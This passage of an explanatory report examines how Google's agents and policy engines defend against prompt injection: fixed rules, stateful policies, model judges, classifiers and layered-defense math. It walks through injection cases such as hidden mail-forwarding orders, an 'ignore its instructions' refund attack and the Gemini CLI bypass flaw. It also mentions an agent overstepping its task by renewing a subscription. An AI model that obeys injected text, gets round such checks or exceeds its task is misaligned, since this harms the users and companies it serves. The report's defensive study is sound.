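| 1st | Allow | $99 | Allow |
| 2nd | Allow | $198 | Ask |
| 3rd | Allow | $297 | Ask |
| 4th | Allow | $396 | Ask |
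| 5th | Allow | $495 | Ask |
| 6th to 10th | Allow | $594 each time | Block |

The agent can now spend at most $495, and only if the user says yes four times. The last row stays at $594 because a blocked purchase adds nothing to the total.

The running total has drawbacks too. On a day when the user has approved a $450 flight, the engine would block a $60 taxi. It could instead count only the purchases that went through without a prompt, since she has already approved the others. A patient attacker could still spend $99 every day. The engine also has to add each amount when it approves the purchase. If it waited for the shop's confirmation, it would compare ten simultaneous proposals with a total of zero and allow them all.

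### Rules that remember earlier actions

Researchers at Google built a prototype engine for the stateful policies that *Sapien* proposes. As in Conseca, a shielded model writes a policy for each task, but a Sapien policy describes which sequences of tool calls the agent may make.

Suppose a user asks, "Pay my Acme invoice". The policy first requires the agent to read the list of invoices, and the engine stores the result. The policy then permits only a payment to Acme for an amount that matches the stored list. The engine would refuse a payment proposed before the agent read the list, a payment to another company, or a payment for an amount that doesn't match the list. A list of permitted tools would allow all three, because the task requires the payment tool to be on it.

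Sapien's rules can also refer to everything the agent has done in a repeated step, so a policy could add up the ten purchases and refuse the sixth. But each policy covers only one task, so if the purchases came from ten separate requests, the total would start from zero each time. A spending limit therefore needs an engine that keeps its total from one task to the next. *Sapien* suggests that companies put a separate confirmation policy after its own check for high-stakes actions, which leaves room for such an engine.

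The researchers tested the prototype on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 short tasks, and on Toolathlon, whose 108 tasks can each take dozens of steps. To measure security, they assumed an attacker already controlled the agent completely and checked whether the policy still permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. The ranges below cover four models, and the Toolathlon figures are for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

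| | No policy | List of permitted tools | Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo: attacks ruled out, of 949 | 0% | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon: attacks ruled out, of 212 | 0% | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| AgentDojo: average time per task | 12–62 s | 30–62 s | 66–144 s |
| Toolathlon: average time per task | 548 s | 577 s | 679 s |

Sapien's advantage is larger on Toolathlon because the attackers' goals there mostly involve tools that the task needs. The researchers wrote those goals themselves, so the difference between the columns is more informative than the exact percentages. The test is harsh in giving no credit for a model's own resistance to attack, but generous in assuming that the model writing the policy works properly.

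The agents completed nearly as many tasks with Sapien as without it. They completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks on AgentDojo and came within 4% on Toolathlon. The main drawback is speed, as Toolathlon tasks took 24% longer and the shorter AgentDojo tasks slowed down much more in proportion. Nearly all of the delay comes from writing the policy, which took 148 seconds per Toolathlon task. Checking a tool call against a finished policy takes less than a millisecond, unless the rule requires calling a model. A developer who writes the running-total rule once, by hand, would therefore add no noticeable delay.

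### Writing a rule for Gemini CLI

Google also ships a policy engine whose rules anyone can read. It is part of Gemini CLI, a terminal agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. According to Virtualization Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026), Google now steers individual developers to a successor, Antigravity CLI. Organizations with the right licenses and people with paid API keys keep access to Gemini CLI.

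Google's *Policy engine*, the documentation for this component, describes a rule as a set of conditions, a decision and a priority. The decisions are `allow`, `deny` and `ask_user`, which match the three verdicts in Díaz and colleagues' paper. Suppose a company doesn't want the agent to publish code. Its administrator could write this rule:

```toml
[[rule]]
toolName = "run_shell_command"
commandPrefix = "git push"
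decision = "deny"
priority = 10
```

The rule applies when the agent calls the tool for running commands and the command starts with `git push`, which sends a programmer's changes to a shared server. Rules can also match the MCP server that provides a tool, a pattern in the tool's inputs, the sub-agent making the call, or the tool's own read-only label.

Now suppose a developer at the company is tired of prompts and writes a rule of her own that allows every command starting with `git`, with priority 900. If the agent proposes `git push`, both rules match. To resolve the conflict, the engine calculates a final priority for each rule:

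final priority = tier + (rule's priority ÷ 1,000)

The tier depends on who wrote the rule. Gemini CLI's built-in rules have tier 1, rules from extensions 2, rules from the project folder 3, the user's rules 4 and the administrator's rules 5. The developer's rule scores 4.900 and the administrator's 5.010, so the engine blocks the command. For `git status`, which only displays information, her rule is the only one of the two that matches, and the command runs without a prompt. A rule's own priority can't exceed 999, so the developer can never outrank her administrator, whatever number she chooses. (Some of Google's worked examples start administrators' rules at 4 instead of 5, but the order comes out the same.)

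If no custom rule matches, Gemini CLI generally lets the agent read files and asks the user before it writes files or runs commands. When nobody is there to answer, the engine treats `ask_user` as `deny`. A `deny` rule that covers a whole tool also hides the tool from the model, so the model can't propose using it.

The engine compares text, so a rule can miss an action that is written another way. Google's introductory example denies commands that start with `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it. The rule doesn't match if the agent writes `rm -fr` instead, or deletes the folder with a short Python script. Normally the user would still get a prompt, because running any command requires one by default. But in Gemini CLI's "yolo" mode, which approves every tool call automatically, the folder would be deleted without a prompt.

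*Sapien* explains that commands are much harder to restrict than payments because a payment tool has a recipient and an amount that a rule can check, while a tool that runs code accepts any program. In the Toolathlon tests, the researchers withheld one such tool, which runs Python, from every agent.

### Rules that have no effect

A company might want to keep its rules in the project folder so that everyone working on the project gets the same ones. Google's *Gemini CLI release notes* announced support for project-level policies on February 27, 2026. In August, Google warned in its documentation that this tier was "currently non-functional" and that rules placed there would have no effect. Releasebot's *Gemini CLI Updates & Release Notes*, which reproduces Google's notes, lists no fix in any version up to 0.64, released on October 14. Google advises using the user or administrator tiers instead.

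Leaving project-level rules switched off may be safer, although Google doesn't make this argument. The rules in a project folder come from whoever wrote the project, and they belong to a tier that outranks the built-in rules. A programmer who downloads a stranger's code could therefore also download a rule that allows every command.

Other rules can stop working because of small mistakes. The engine misreads MCP server names that contain an underscore, and rules about those servers may then fail silently. The engine also ignores the administrator's rules if ordinary users can edit the folder that holds them. This protects against tampering, but one wrong setting on the folder removes all the company's restrictions. The simplest way to find such failures is to ask the agent to do something forbidden, on a machine where it can do no harm, and see whether the engine stops it.

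### The April 2026 advisory

On April 24, 2026, Google disclosed in a GitHub advisory that Gemini CLI had skipped two of its safety checks in some modes. OSV, a public database of software flaws, has the full text under *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). Corgea's *Gemini CLI* also lists the flaw as CVE-2026-12537.

One of the checks was folder trust. Gemini CLI runs in a restricted mode and ignores a folder's settings unless the user has marked the folder as trusted, according to Google's *Trusted Folders*. Google had made "untrusted" the default in January. But in headless mode, which runs without a person at the keyboard, Gemini CLI trusted every folder automatically. Many projects use headless mode on GitHub to review code that strangers submit. A stranger could run commands on the project's machine, without having to fool the model, by including a settings file with malicious environment variables,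 which are values that programs read when they start.

Gemini CLI also failed to enforce its list of permitted commands in yolo mode, so the agent could run any command. A project might use the agent to sort bug reports and permit only `echo`, a harmless command that prints text. If an attacker hid instructions in a bug report and the model followed them, no other safeguard would stop the agent from running the attacker's commands.

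The advisory gives the flaw a severity score of 10.0, the maximum. An attacker could exploit it over the internet without an account or any action by the victim. The flaw affected only headless use, but that includes every project that runs Gemini CLI through Google's GitHub tool, run-gemini-cli. Elad Meged of Novee Security and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security reported it through Google's reward program.

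Google fixed it in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of run-gemini-cli. Headless mode now requires someone to trust a folder explicitly, and the policy engine applies the list of permitted commands in yolo mode as well. According to The Hacker News' *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI CI RCE* (2026), Google recommended that projects handling only trusted input can set a variable that declares the folder trusted. Projects that handle strangers' input should first follow Google's advice on protecting the workflow, and then set the same variable. A maintainer who skips that advice can still restore the old behavior for folders with one line.

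Google had to make further changes after that release, each concerning another route to the same tools. In July, it added the trust check to the server through which other agents can use Gemini CLI. Version 0.59 made the program treat a folder as untrusted when it couldn't tell whether it was trusted, and version 0.64 corrected how headless mode passes on the trust decision.

Fixed rules work only if every proposed tool call passes through the engine and nothing can bypass it, which *Sapien* states as an assumption. The rules in Gemini CLI were sound in April, but in two modes the program didn't apply them. Anyone who assesses a policy engine should therefore list every way the agent can reach a tool, including unattended runs and requests from other agents, and test the rules on each.

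### Checking traffic in the cloud

Google's cloud platform puts its checks outside the agent's software, so changing the agent's settings can't bypass them. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, Google's two hosting services for agents, Agent Runtime and Gemini Enterprise, automatically send traffic through Agent Gateway.

When an agent calls an outside tool, the gateway identifies the agent and looks up its permissions. By default, it blocks a tool unless the company has listed it in a central registry and explicitly authorized it. An administrator can grant or refuse access based on the tool's name and whether it is read-only. These limits apply even if the agent's developer forgot to set any. However, once the company grants the mailbox assistant a forwarding tool, this check lets the invoice through.

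The gateway inspects only network traffic, so it can't check a function that runs inside the agent's own program, such as one that deletes a local file. Rules about specific tools work only for tools that use MCP. For other web traffic, the gateway can block a destination but can't identify which function the agent is calling.

Incoming requests get less protection. The gateway does not enforce access permissions on requests that people or other programs send to an agent, although a company can have it screen the content of those requests for attacks. If a company leaves the gateway's audit mode on, the gateway logs violations without enforcing the rules.

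The rules Google Cloud describes cover which tools an agent may use, so a spending limit would probably need an additional mechanism. The gateway can pass a decision to an authorization engine that the company provides, which could track total spending. Google also offers semantic governance policies, which rely on a model's judgment, for risky combinations of tools.

### The $10,000 refund

*Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* (Saboo and Dong, August 2026) presents a sample agent that combines fixed rules with other protections. "Zero-trust" here means the design assumes an attacker can fool the model. The agent handles refunds for a shop. In the sample attack, a customer whose order cost $149 tells the agent to ignore its instructions, refund $10,000 and run a script that prints secret settings from the computer.

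The first protection is a signature on every change to the database. Each agent signs its refund records with its own cryptographic key, which stays inside secure hardware. The database checks the signature before it accepts a record. If someone later changes $149 to $10,000 directly in the database, the signature no longer matches and a regular scan raises an alarm. But the signature proves only which agent wrote the record, so if an attacker tricks the agent into issuing a $10,000 refund, that record will also have a valid signature.

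The agent also writes and runs short Python scripts, for example to work out a restocking fee. Argument checks can't do much about arbitrary code, so the sample runs each script in a sandbox with no network connection, little memory and a five-second time limit. The sandbox is built on gVisor, software that sits between the script and the computer's operating system. If an attacker gets the agent to run a script that collects secrets, the script can't send them anywhere.

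The remaining protection is a gateway that applies fixed checks to the customer's message and to the agent's database commands. The message check looks for a short list of suspicious phrases. It misses the attack message in Saboo and Dong's own post because one extra word keeps the message from matching any phrase on the list. The command check then blocks the $10,000 refund because any command that updates an order must contain the text "149.00".

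That check works for the demonstration but would be a bad rule in a real shop. It would block a correct refund of $80 on another order. It would also allow a refund of $10,149.00, because that amount written without the comma contains "149.00". The code's four automated tests would not detect either mistake. A proper rule would look up the price of the order and compare it with the refund. It would also need to keep track of earlier refunds, or the agent could refund the same $149 order ten times.

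### What the rules can't judge

Díaz and colleagues concede that writing complete rules for a policy engine is complicated and doesn't scale well when the range of actions is huge. Toolathlon has more than 600 tools, so a company that wanted a rule for every ordered pair would need about 360,000 rules.

They also admit that rules often lack context, and so may block legitimate actions or allow harmful ones that nobody anticipated. Their example is an agent that reads a document and then sends an email. The user may have asked for this to send a colleague a summary, but the same two steps can also leak the document to an attacker.

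Stateful rules help with part of this problem. For a request to summarize a file and email it to Alice, a Sapien policy can require the agent to read that file first, and then allow a single email, only to Alice's address. Fixed rules can't determine whether the email is a faithful summary. Of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out, 82% on AgentDojo and 84% on Toolathlon depended on meaning in this way. Usually the harm was in the text the agent wrote. In one Toolathlon attack, the agent is asked to compile interview feedback, and the attacker tries to turn a candidate's rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The agent reads the right files and writes to the right place, but the content is false.

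An engine that checks tool calls also can't ensure that an agent completes its task. If hidden text causes the agent to stop working, or an assistant leaves an urgent deadline notice out of its summary, there is no forbidden call to block.

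## Defenses that rely on a model's judgment

A fixed rule can check where an email is going, but it can't judge whether the email's text is a faithful summary. For such questions, Díaz and colleagues propose a second layer of defense that uses AI models to look for risks in what an agent reads, writes and plans. Developers can train the agent's own model to resist attacks, screen text with smaller models, or have a model judge what the agent is about to do. These techniques can fail in unpredictable ways.

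### Training the model to resist

In adversarial training, the developer trains the model on many examples of attacks, such as emails with hidden instructions, each paired with the response the model should produce. The model usually learns to ignore the hidden instruction and do what the user asked, but it can also learn to flag the text for closer inspection.

Google used an automated attacker to generate prompt injections that targeted sensitive information in realistic scenarios, and Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini to answer the user's original request despite them. It calls this "model hardening" and reports that attacks succeeded less often afterwards, with no significant effect on normal tasks.

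Developers often combine the training with marks around untrusted text, such as delimiters or role tags, so that the model learns to treat marked text as data. Chrome uses one such technique, spotlighting, which directs the model to strongly prefer the user's and system's instructions over anything on the page. In one form of spotlighting, software puts a special character between all the words of the untrusted text, so an attacker can't escape the marked passage by typing a fake closing delimiter. Parker doesn't specify which form Chrome uses.

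The protected model receives the user's request, the developer's instructions and the hostile text, so it is well placed to tell a colleague's ordinary request from an attack. But the attacker's words also reach the model they are meant to persuade, and the style of a text can affect the model more than how the text is marked, as Ye and colleagues found for labels. Training also works best against attacks similar to the training examples.

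### Screening what goes in and comes out

A guard model, or classifier, is typically a smaller model trained only to recognize signs of attack. It might check an incoming email for text that reads like an instruction, or the agent's answer for a suspicious link. In the mailbox example, it would score the newsletter before the main model read it, and software would remove or flag the message if the score passed a threshold.

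Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks* lists classifiers first among the defenses around the trained model in Gemini. The others include reminding the model to stay on the user's task, removing suspicious web addresses, and asking the user for confirmation. Google Cloud sells a similar screening tool, Model Armor, which scans prompts and responses for injection attempts, personal information and hate speech.

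In Chrome, a classifier checks every page the agent sees. It runs at the same time as the planning model, so the user doesn't have to wait for each in turn. If the classifier determines that a page is deliberately trying to make the model work against the user's goal, Chrome blocks actions based on that content. Parker concedes that the classifier can't flag everything.

Attacks are rare among ordinary messages, so even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose an assistant reads 10,000 emails, ten of which contain hidden instructions, and the classifier catches 90% of attacks but wrongly flags 1% of harmless emails. It would catch nine attacks and flag about 100 harmless emails, so only about one alarm in twelve would be real. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms but let more attacks through.

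An attacker can also write text to get past the classifier. The classifier is usually smaller than the main model, so it might be unable to interpret a rare language or a simple code that the agent can. Some attacks contain no instructions. If a fraudster sends an invoice with his own account number, it looks ordinary to the classifier, and an agent that pays bills may pay it.

Both training and classifiers need constant upkeep. Gavish describes how Google finds and catalogs new kinds of attack through its own teams and outside researchers, then updates its defenses. Díaz and colleagues add regression tests, which check that old fixes still work, and variant analysis, which tries variations on known attacks. Fixed rules need testing too, but retraining a model doesn't change how they behave.

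### Judging the plan or the action

The remaining technique examines the agent's plan rather than the text. In the version Díaz and colleagues describe, a model reads the plan and estimates the probability that it will end badly. Software can then send a high-risk plan for review or apply stricter rules to it. If the mailbox assistant planned to forward an invoice to an address the user had never written to, a high risk estimate could make the policy engine ask her about every later action in the session. The engine's rules would still be fixed, but the model's estimate would determine which ones applied.

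Such a judge needs information about the task, much of which comes from pages and emails that may be hostile. A judge that reads them can be manipulated just as the agent can, but one that doesn't may lack the facts it needs. Google has shipped two judges that handle this problem differently.

### Chrome's User Alignment Critic

The critic in Chrome is a separate model, built with Gemini, that can veto the agent's actions. For the user who wants the ingredients of a lasagne recipe in her basket at an online grocer, it works like this:

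1. The planning model reads the page, including anything an attacker has hidden there, and proposes an action, such as clicking a button.
2. The critic receives metadata about the proposed action. The design keeps unfiltered web content away from it.
3. The critic judges whether the action serves the user's stated goal, and approves or rejects it.
4. If the critic approves, the browser carries out the action. If not, the planning model receives feedback and makes a new plan.
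5. After repeated rejections, the planning model can hand control back to the user.

Parker credits two earlier ideas for the design, Google DeepMind's CaMeL and the dual-LLM pattern that Willison proposed in 2023. In the dual-LLM pattern, one model controls the tools and never reads untrusted text, while another reads that text and has no tools. Chrome lets the model that reads untrusted text propose actions, and the model shielded from that text can veto them.

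The critic can stop some attacks that Chrome's limits on websites don't prevent. For example, a hidden comment under the recipe might tell the agent to post the user's phone number in a review on the grocer's site. The critic can block the post because writing a review has nothing to do with filling a basket. This could work even if the attacker fully controlled the planning model.

If the hidden comment asks for an expensive bottle of wine instead, the critic has a much harder decision. Many lasagne recipes call for wine, and the critic can't read this one to check. If it approves the wine, the attacker's bottle goes into the basket, but if it rejects wine, the agent can't buy any for cooks whose recipes need it. Parker acknowledges that the critic has less context than the planning model but argues that its job is also simpler, which is true for the phone number but not for the wine.

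The critic's isolation also depends on what counts as metadata, which Parker doesn't define. If the metadata excludes the text that the agent proposes to type into a form, the critic can't distinguish a delivery note containing "ring the bell" from one containing the user's password. But including that text would let a hijacked planning model send the critic a message, such as a claim that the user has approved the action. Parker claims only that the web can't poison the critic "directly", which doesn't rule out this indirect route.

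Rejections with feedback help an uncompromised planning model correct its mistakes, but they also show a hijacked one what to change before it tries again. Returning control to the user after repeated failures limits this, although Parker doesn't say how many attempts are allowed. The critic will also struggle with open-ended requests such as "handle my inbox".

### How Google Cloud checks a tool call

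Google Cloud's semantic governance, which uses Conseca's design, does a similar job for the agents that companies build on its platform. An administrator writes rules in ordinary English, of up to 5,000 characters each, and applies them to everything an agent does or to a single tool. Google Cloud describes what happens when the agent's model proposes a tool call:

1. Agent Gateway intercepts the model's response before it gets back to the agent.
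2. The gateway uses the agent's identity to find the rules that apply to it. It sends them to the judge, together with the proposed call and the chat history.
3. The judge, a language model, checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and whether it complies with the rules. The call must pass both checks.
4. If it passes, the agent receives the response and runs the tool. If it fails, the agent receives a denial with a reason that it can pass on to the user.

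The check against the user's request is on by default and works even if the company has written no rules. A company can turn it off and rely on its rules alone.

The table applies the two checks to five cases. The first two come from Google's documentation. The other three come from an example Google published for a finance team's agent, which Pogorelec (2026) describes in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*. The agent's only rule is that, before the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to company addresses.

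| Proposed tool call | Did the user ask for it? | Does it follow the rules? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward incoming mail to an outsider, as a hostile email instructs | No, if the judge reads a vague request sensibly | No rule applies | Should be denied |
| Refund an $89 order, with a $75 limit | Yes | No | Denied |
| Email the results to the company's controller | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Email the results to an investor, with a copy to a personal Gmail account | Yes | No | Denied |
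| Delete draft forecasts, as hidden text in a document instructs | No | No rule permits it | Denied |

### The forwarding instruction

In the first case, a user named Jordan has told an agent to read his new emails each morning and "process what you can". Sasha sends him an email telling any assistant to forward all his incoming mail to an outside address without telling him. The agent's model treats this as a legitimate instruction and proposes a call to the `send_email` tool. The judge must then decide whether the call fits Jordan's request.

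Google Cloud presents its judge as the safeguard against this attack, but explains the check with a much easier example, in which the user asks for a summary of his calendar and the agent tries to send an email. "Process what you can" might well include sending email, so the judge can't reject the call just because it uses the email tool. It has to infer that no sensible person who asked for help with his mail would want all of it copied to a stranger. A good model will probably get this right. If Sasha had asked only for one invoice to go to an address resembling the accountant's, the judge would have much less evidence that the call was wrong.

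It is also unclear how well Google has protected the judge. The judge receives the chat history, but Google Cloud doesn't say whether it first removes the content that the agent has fetched. If that content stays in, the judge reads Sasha's email too. This would help the judge recognize where the idea of forwarding came from, but it would also let Sasha write instructions to the judge as well as the agent.

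### The $89 refund

In the refund case, a customer asks a company's agent to refund an $89 order, and the agent's model proposes the refund. The call matches the request, so it passes the first check. But the company prohibits automatic refunds of more than $75, so the judge denies the call.

Ordinary software can compare 89 with 75, so this check doesn't need a language model. A judge makes more sense for a rule that software can't easily express, such as another of Google's examples, which requires the agent to verify approvals before submitting an invoice.

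Suppose the agent instead proposes one refund of $75 and another of $14. Each complies with the wording of the rule. The judge has the chat history and might recognize the second refund as a way around the limit, but it might take the rule literally and allow both. Checking the limit against a running total would remove the need for this judgment.

If the judge's reason for a denial mentions the $75 limit, the customer also learns what to ask for next time. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* explains that a company can avoid this by writing its own denial message, which the customer sees in place of the reason.

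### A "policy engine" without fixed verdicts

Google calls the component that runs these checks the "Semantic governance policy engine", or "policy engine" for short. Díaz and colleagues had used "policy engine" for "dependable, deterministic security mechanisms" that work outside the model's reasoning. The new engine also sits outside the agent, and ordinary software intercepts each call and removes the denied ones. But a language model's output determines which calls are denied, so by the 2025 paper's definitions the engine belongs to the reasoning-based layer.

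Conseca used code for enforcement, but Google Cloud doesn't translate its rules into a policy language, so a model interprets the English text again for each call.

The name "policy engine" could mislead a customer who follows the 2025 paper's advice to combine both layers. If she turns on Model Armor and this feature, she may believe she has one layer that relies on a model's judgment and one that doesn't, when both do. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google whom Pogorelec quotes, wrote that the feature's verdicts "may vary" because they come from a probabilistic model, and she recommended using it alongside other controls.

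Variation in the judge's verdicts matters when an agent makes many calls. If the judge wrongly denied 1% of legitimate calls, independently each time, a task with 20 calls would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong denial. A hijacked agent also gets more chances to get past the judge by repeating its proposals, which is a good reason to stop an agent after a few denials.

Like Agent Gateway's audit mode, a dry-run mode records the judge's verdicts and reasons without blocking anything, so a company can rewrite rules that cause wrong denials. Running the judge also costs money. In Google's sample log entry, the judge used 1,859 tokens to approve one refund. At that rate, 34 tool calls in an afternoon would use about 63,000 tokens, and probably more, since the chat history gets longer.

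The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece as the model writes them, so developers have to turn streaming off. According to *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026), it doesn't evaluate text-only replies either. It would therefore miss an invoice number leaked through an image address.

Semantic governance entered public preview on June 29, 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Faisal gives November 20 as the launch date, but the notes have no such entry for that day. They do list a November 10 change that lets companies govern agents in several projects from one place. Semantic governance was still in preview in late November.

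Faisal also reports that Google promised a follow-up post testing semantic governance on AgentDojo, the benchmark used to test Sapien. Google had apparently not published the results by early December. Until it does, the only public evidence that this judge works is Google's own examples. A useful test would report how many attacks the judge blocks and how many legitimate tasks it interrupts, and would include attacks aimed at the judge itself.

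### How often attacks still succeed

Google has published more about how well its models resist attack than about its judges. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind tests Gemini when it can use tools and access a user's data. The testers make their automated attacks as strong as they can because weak attacks reveal little, as Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains. An attacking model writes an injection, tries it on Gemini and improves it based on the result. The testers then measure how often the finished injection extracts sensitive information from varied conversations that the attacking model has never seen.

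One such attack, Tree of Attacks with Pruning, keeps the promising injections in each round and discards the rest. SecurityWeek reported that its success rate in an email scenario fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5. Adversarial training probably accounts for much of the improvement, though the two models also differ in other ways. The attack still worked more than half the time on a model that Google had trained to resist it. Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded much less often in the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because the competition counted every failed draft, while Google DeepMind measured injections already refined over many rounds.

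In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues applied the same idea to other people's defenses in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 published defenses against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, which are users' attempts to get around a model's restrictions. The defenses included spotlighting, specially trained models and classifiers. The researchers adapted their attack to each defense, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human testers.

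Attacks adapted to each defense broke most of the defenses with success rates above 90%, although the original tests had found rates near zero for the majority. Those tests had mostly used fixed sets of attacks or weak automated ones, which didn't adjust to the defense. A defense like spotlighting can still be useful, because most attackers won't put that much effort into beating it. But a low attack success rate is weak evidence that a defense works unless the testers were trying to beat that particular defense.

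Google tests Chrome's defenses continuously. According to Parker, automated systems generate malicious websites in a sandbox, using language models to expand on attacks that security researchers wrote. They concentrate on attacks that could reach many people, such as those in social media posts and advertisements, and on lasting harm, such as payments and stolen passwords. Engineers see how each change to Chrome affects the attacks' success rate. Parker's post doesn't include these rates, so outsiders can't tell how much the critic adds to the classifier and the trained model.

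Some of the evidence on the newest Gemini models comes from PromptArmor, an AI security company. Its *FrontierBreach* benchmark tests models on long office tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, with attacks that aim to steal data, install ransomware or manipulate systems. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon, which Google made generally available on November 10, 2026. If that is right, the model withstood every other published test it faced, a big improvement on Gemini 2.5. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but a single confirmed success is enough to show that the model isn't immune.

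## Whether the case for combining rules and model judgment holds

Díaz and colleagues argue for protecting agents with fixed rules and model judgment together. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Fixed rules lack context, so they block harmless actions and allow harmful ones.
2. Attackers can fool a model, so its judgment guarantees nothing.
3. Rules and models fail in different ways, so one can catch what the other misses.
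4. Agents therefore need both.

The paper states that rules lack context and that models can be fooled. It only implies that the two fail in different cases, by presenting model judgment as a way to make up for the limits of rules. The case for combining them depends on this difference, because two safeguards that fail on the same attacks protect little better than one. The paper gives no failure rates for either layer or for the two combined.

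### Rules that lack context

CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design for secure agents, includes a payment rule that can block payments the user wants and allow inflated ones. The agent may send money only if the recipient comes from the user's own request and is entitled to see the details of the payment. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each problem. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill that arrived by email, the rule blocks the payment because the recipient's details come from the bill. If the user asks it to pay Joe back for flowers from a certain shop, the agent may look up the price online, where hidden text can inflate it. The rule allows that payment because it checks the recipient but not the amount.

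Fixing each problem creates another. A rule that accepted recipients from emailed bills would also accept one from a forged bill, and a limit on the amount would have to be high enough to allow every honest repayment.

An agent can go beyond its task without breaking any rule. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices, notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The company may allow payments of that size to that vendor, but nobody asked the agent to commit the company to a contract.

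Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* that rules about connections can stop an agent from reaching an unapproved service, but not from sharing too much private information with an approved one, for example by giving a restaurant-booking service a medical detail.

The premise is weaker for rules that track earlier actions or where data came from, as Sapien's and CaMeL's do. Some rules also need no context. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), a fixed filter on the model's output stopped every leak across 15,000 attacks on embedded secrets. Such a filter works when the text to block is known in advance, but it would have much more trouble with a confidential fact that the model has rephrased. So the premise holds mainly where the harm depends on what a text means, as it did in more than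 four-fifths of the attacks that Sapien failed to rule out.

### Judgment that guarantees nothing

Hardly anyone disputes that attackers can fool a model, and Nasr and colleagues broke most of the 12 defenses they attacked. Short tests can hide this weakness. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, the "sandwich" defense, which repeats the user's task after the untrusted text, leaked in 0.4% of attacks over 25 rounds and 3.8% over 277 rounds, as the automated attacker kept adapting. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025), Willison gives a detector that catches 99% of attacks "a failing grade", because attackers will look for the other 1%.

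A rule guarantees control only over what it checks, and only if every tool call passes through it, which was not the case in Gemini CLI before April 2026. The advantage of rules is that engineers can work out in advance which actions a rule will allow, whereas nobody can list all the texts that will fool a model.

### What a second layer adds

According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), "everyone recommends layers and nobody says what a layer is worth". How much a layer adds depends on whether it fails on the same attacks as the other layers.

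Take two checks that each miss 5% of attacks. All the numbers in this example are invented. If the checks fail independently, an attack gets past both 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time. If every text that fools one also fools the other, the figure stays at 5%. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) gives the exact formula for the cases in between:

share that gets past both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

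Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the failures, from 0 for unrelated failures to 1 for identical ones. With two miss rates of 5%, the formula reduces to 0.25% + 4.75% × ρ:

| Correlation (ρ) | Attacks that get past both checks | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 22% |
| 0.1 | 0.73% | 52% |
| 0.3 | 1.68% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 2.63% | 93% |
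| 1 | 5% | 99% |

The last column assumes that attempts are independent. An attacker who repeated one failed attack would succeed less often than the column shows, and one who adjusted the attack after each failure would probably succeed more often. Even with ideal layers, someone who can send 100 emails has about a one-in-five chance of getting at least one attack through. A small correlation between the layers' failures more than doubles that chance.

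Two checks can tend to fail together even when nothing connects them. Suppose 90% of attacks are crude and both checks always catch them, while the other 10% are subtle and each check independently misses half of them. Each check misses 5% of all attacks, but both miss a quarter of the subtle ones. That is 2.5% of all attacks, ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent overall. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) traces this result to Eckhardt and Lee, who showed that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately developed programs fail together. It also cites evidence that when models from different vendors are both wrong, they give the same wrong answer more than half the time. A company that has one vendor's model check another's therefore shouldn't multiply their miss rates to estimate how often both will fail.

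A second check can help even if its errors are correlated with the first's, as long as it stops something that the first let through. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, every defense that relied on a model let through at least one leak with a severity score of 0.9 or more. Several of these defenses combined still leaked, but the worst leak in 5,000 attacks scored 0.10.

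A fixed rule and a model should share fewer weaknesses than two models would, since persuasive wording has no effect on a rule. Google's third premise therefore holds for attacks that work by persuasion.

The miss rates still can't be multiplied, because a rule allows the same actions every time rather than failing at random. An attacker who knows the rule can choose an allowed action and then has to get past only the model. If the rule permits forwarding to saved contacts and the attacker controls a saved contact's account, the combined miss rate for that attack is the model's 5%, not 0.25%.

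Adding a rule to model judgment limits the damage. Suppose each successful attack costs the user $2,000. If the model misses 0.25% of attacks, 100 attempts cost her $500 on average, but an attacker who finds wording that works every time could take $200,000. A rule that tracks her total spending and caps it at $500 a day limits her loss to $500 that day, even if every model check fails. The cap doesn't protect her email, which needs its own limits.

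Google's conclusion therefore holds, because rules can eliminate the worst outcomes and models can make the remaining ones rarer. It doesn't rest on multiplying two miss rates to get a tiny number. The combination works only if the rules don't depend on the model. Díaz and colleagues suggest that a model's risk estimate could trigger stricter rules. If an attacker manipulated that estimate, the stricter rules would never apply, so any essential limit has to be in force all the time.

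### Security from the design of the system

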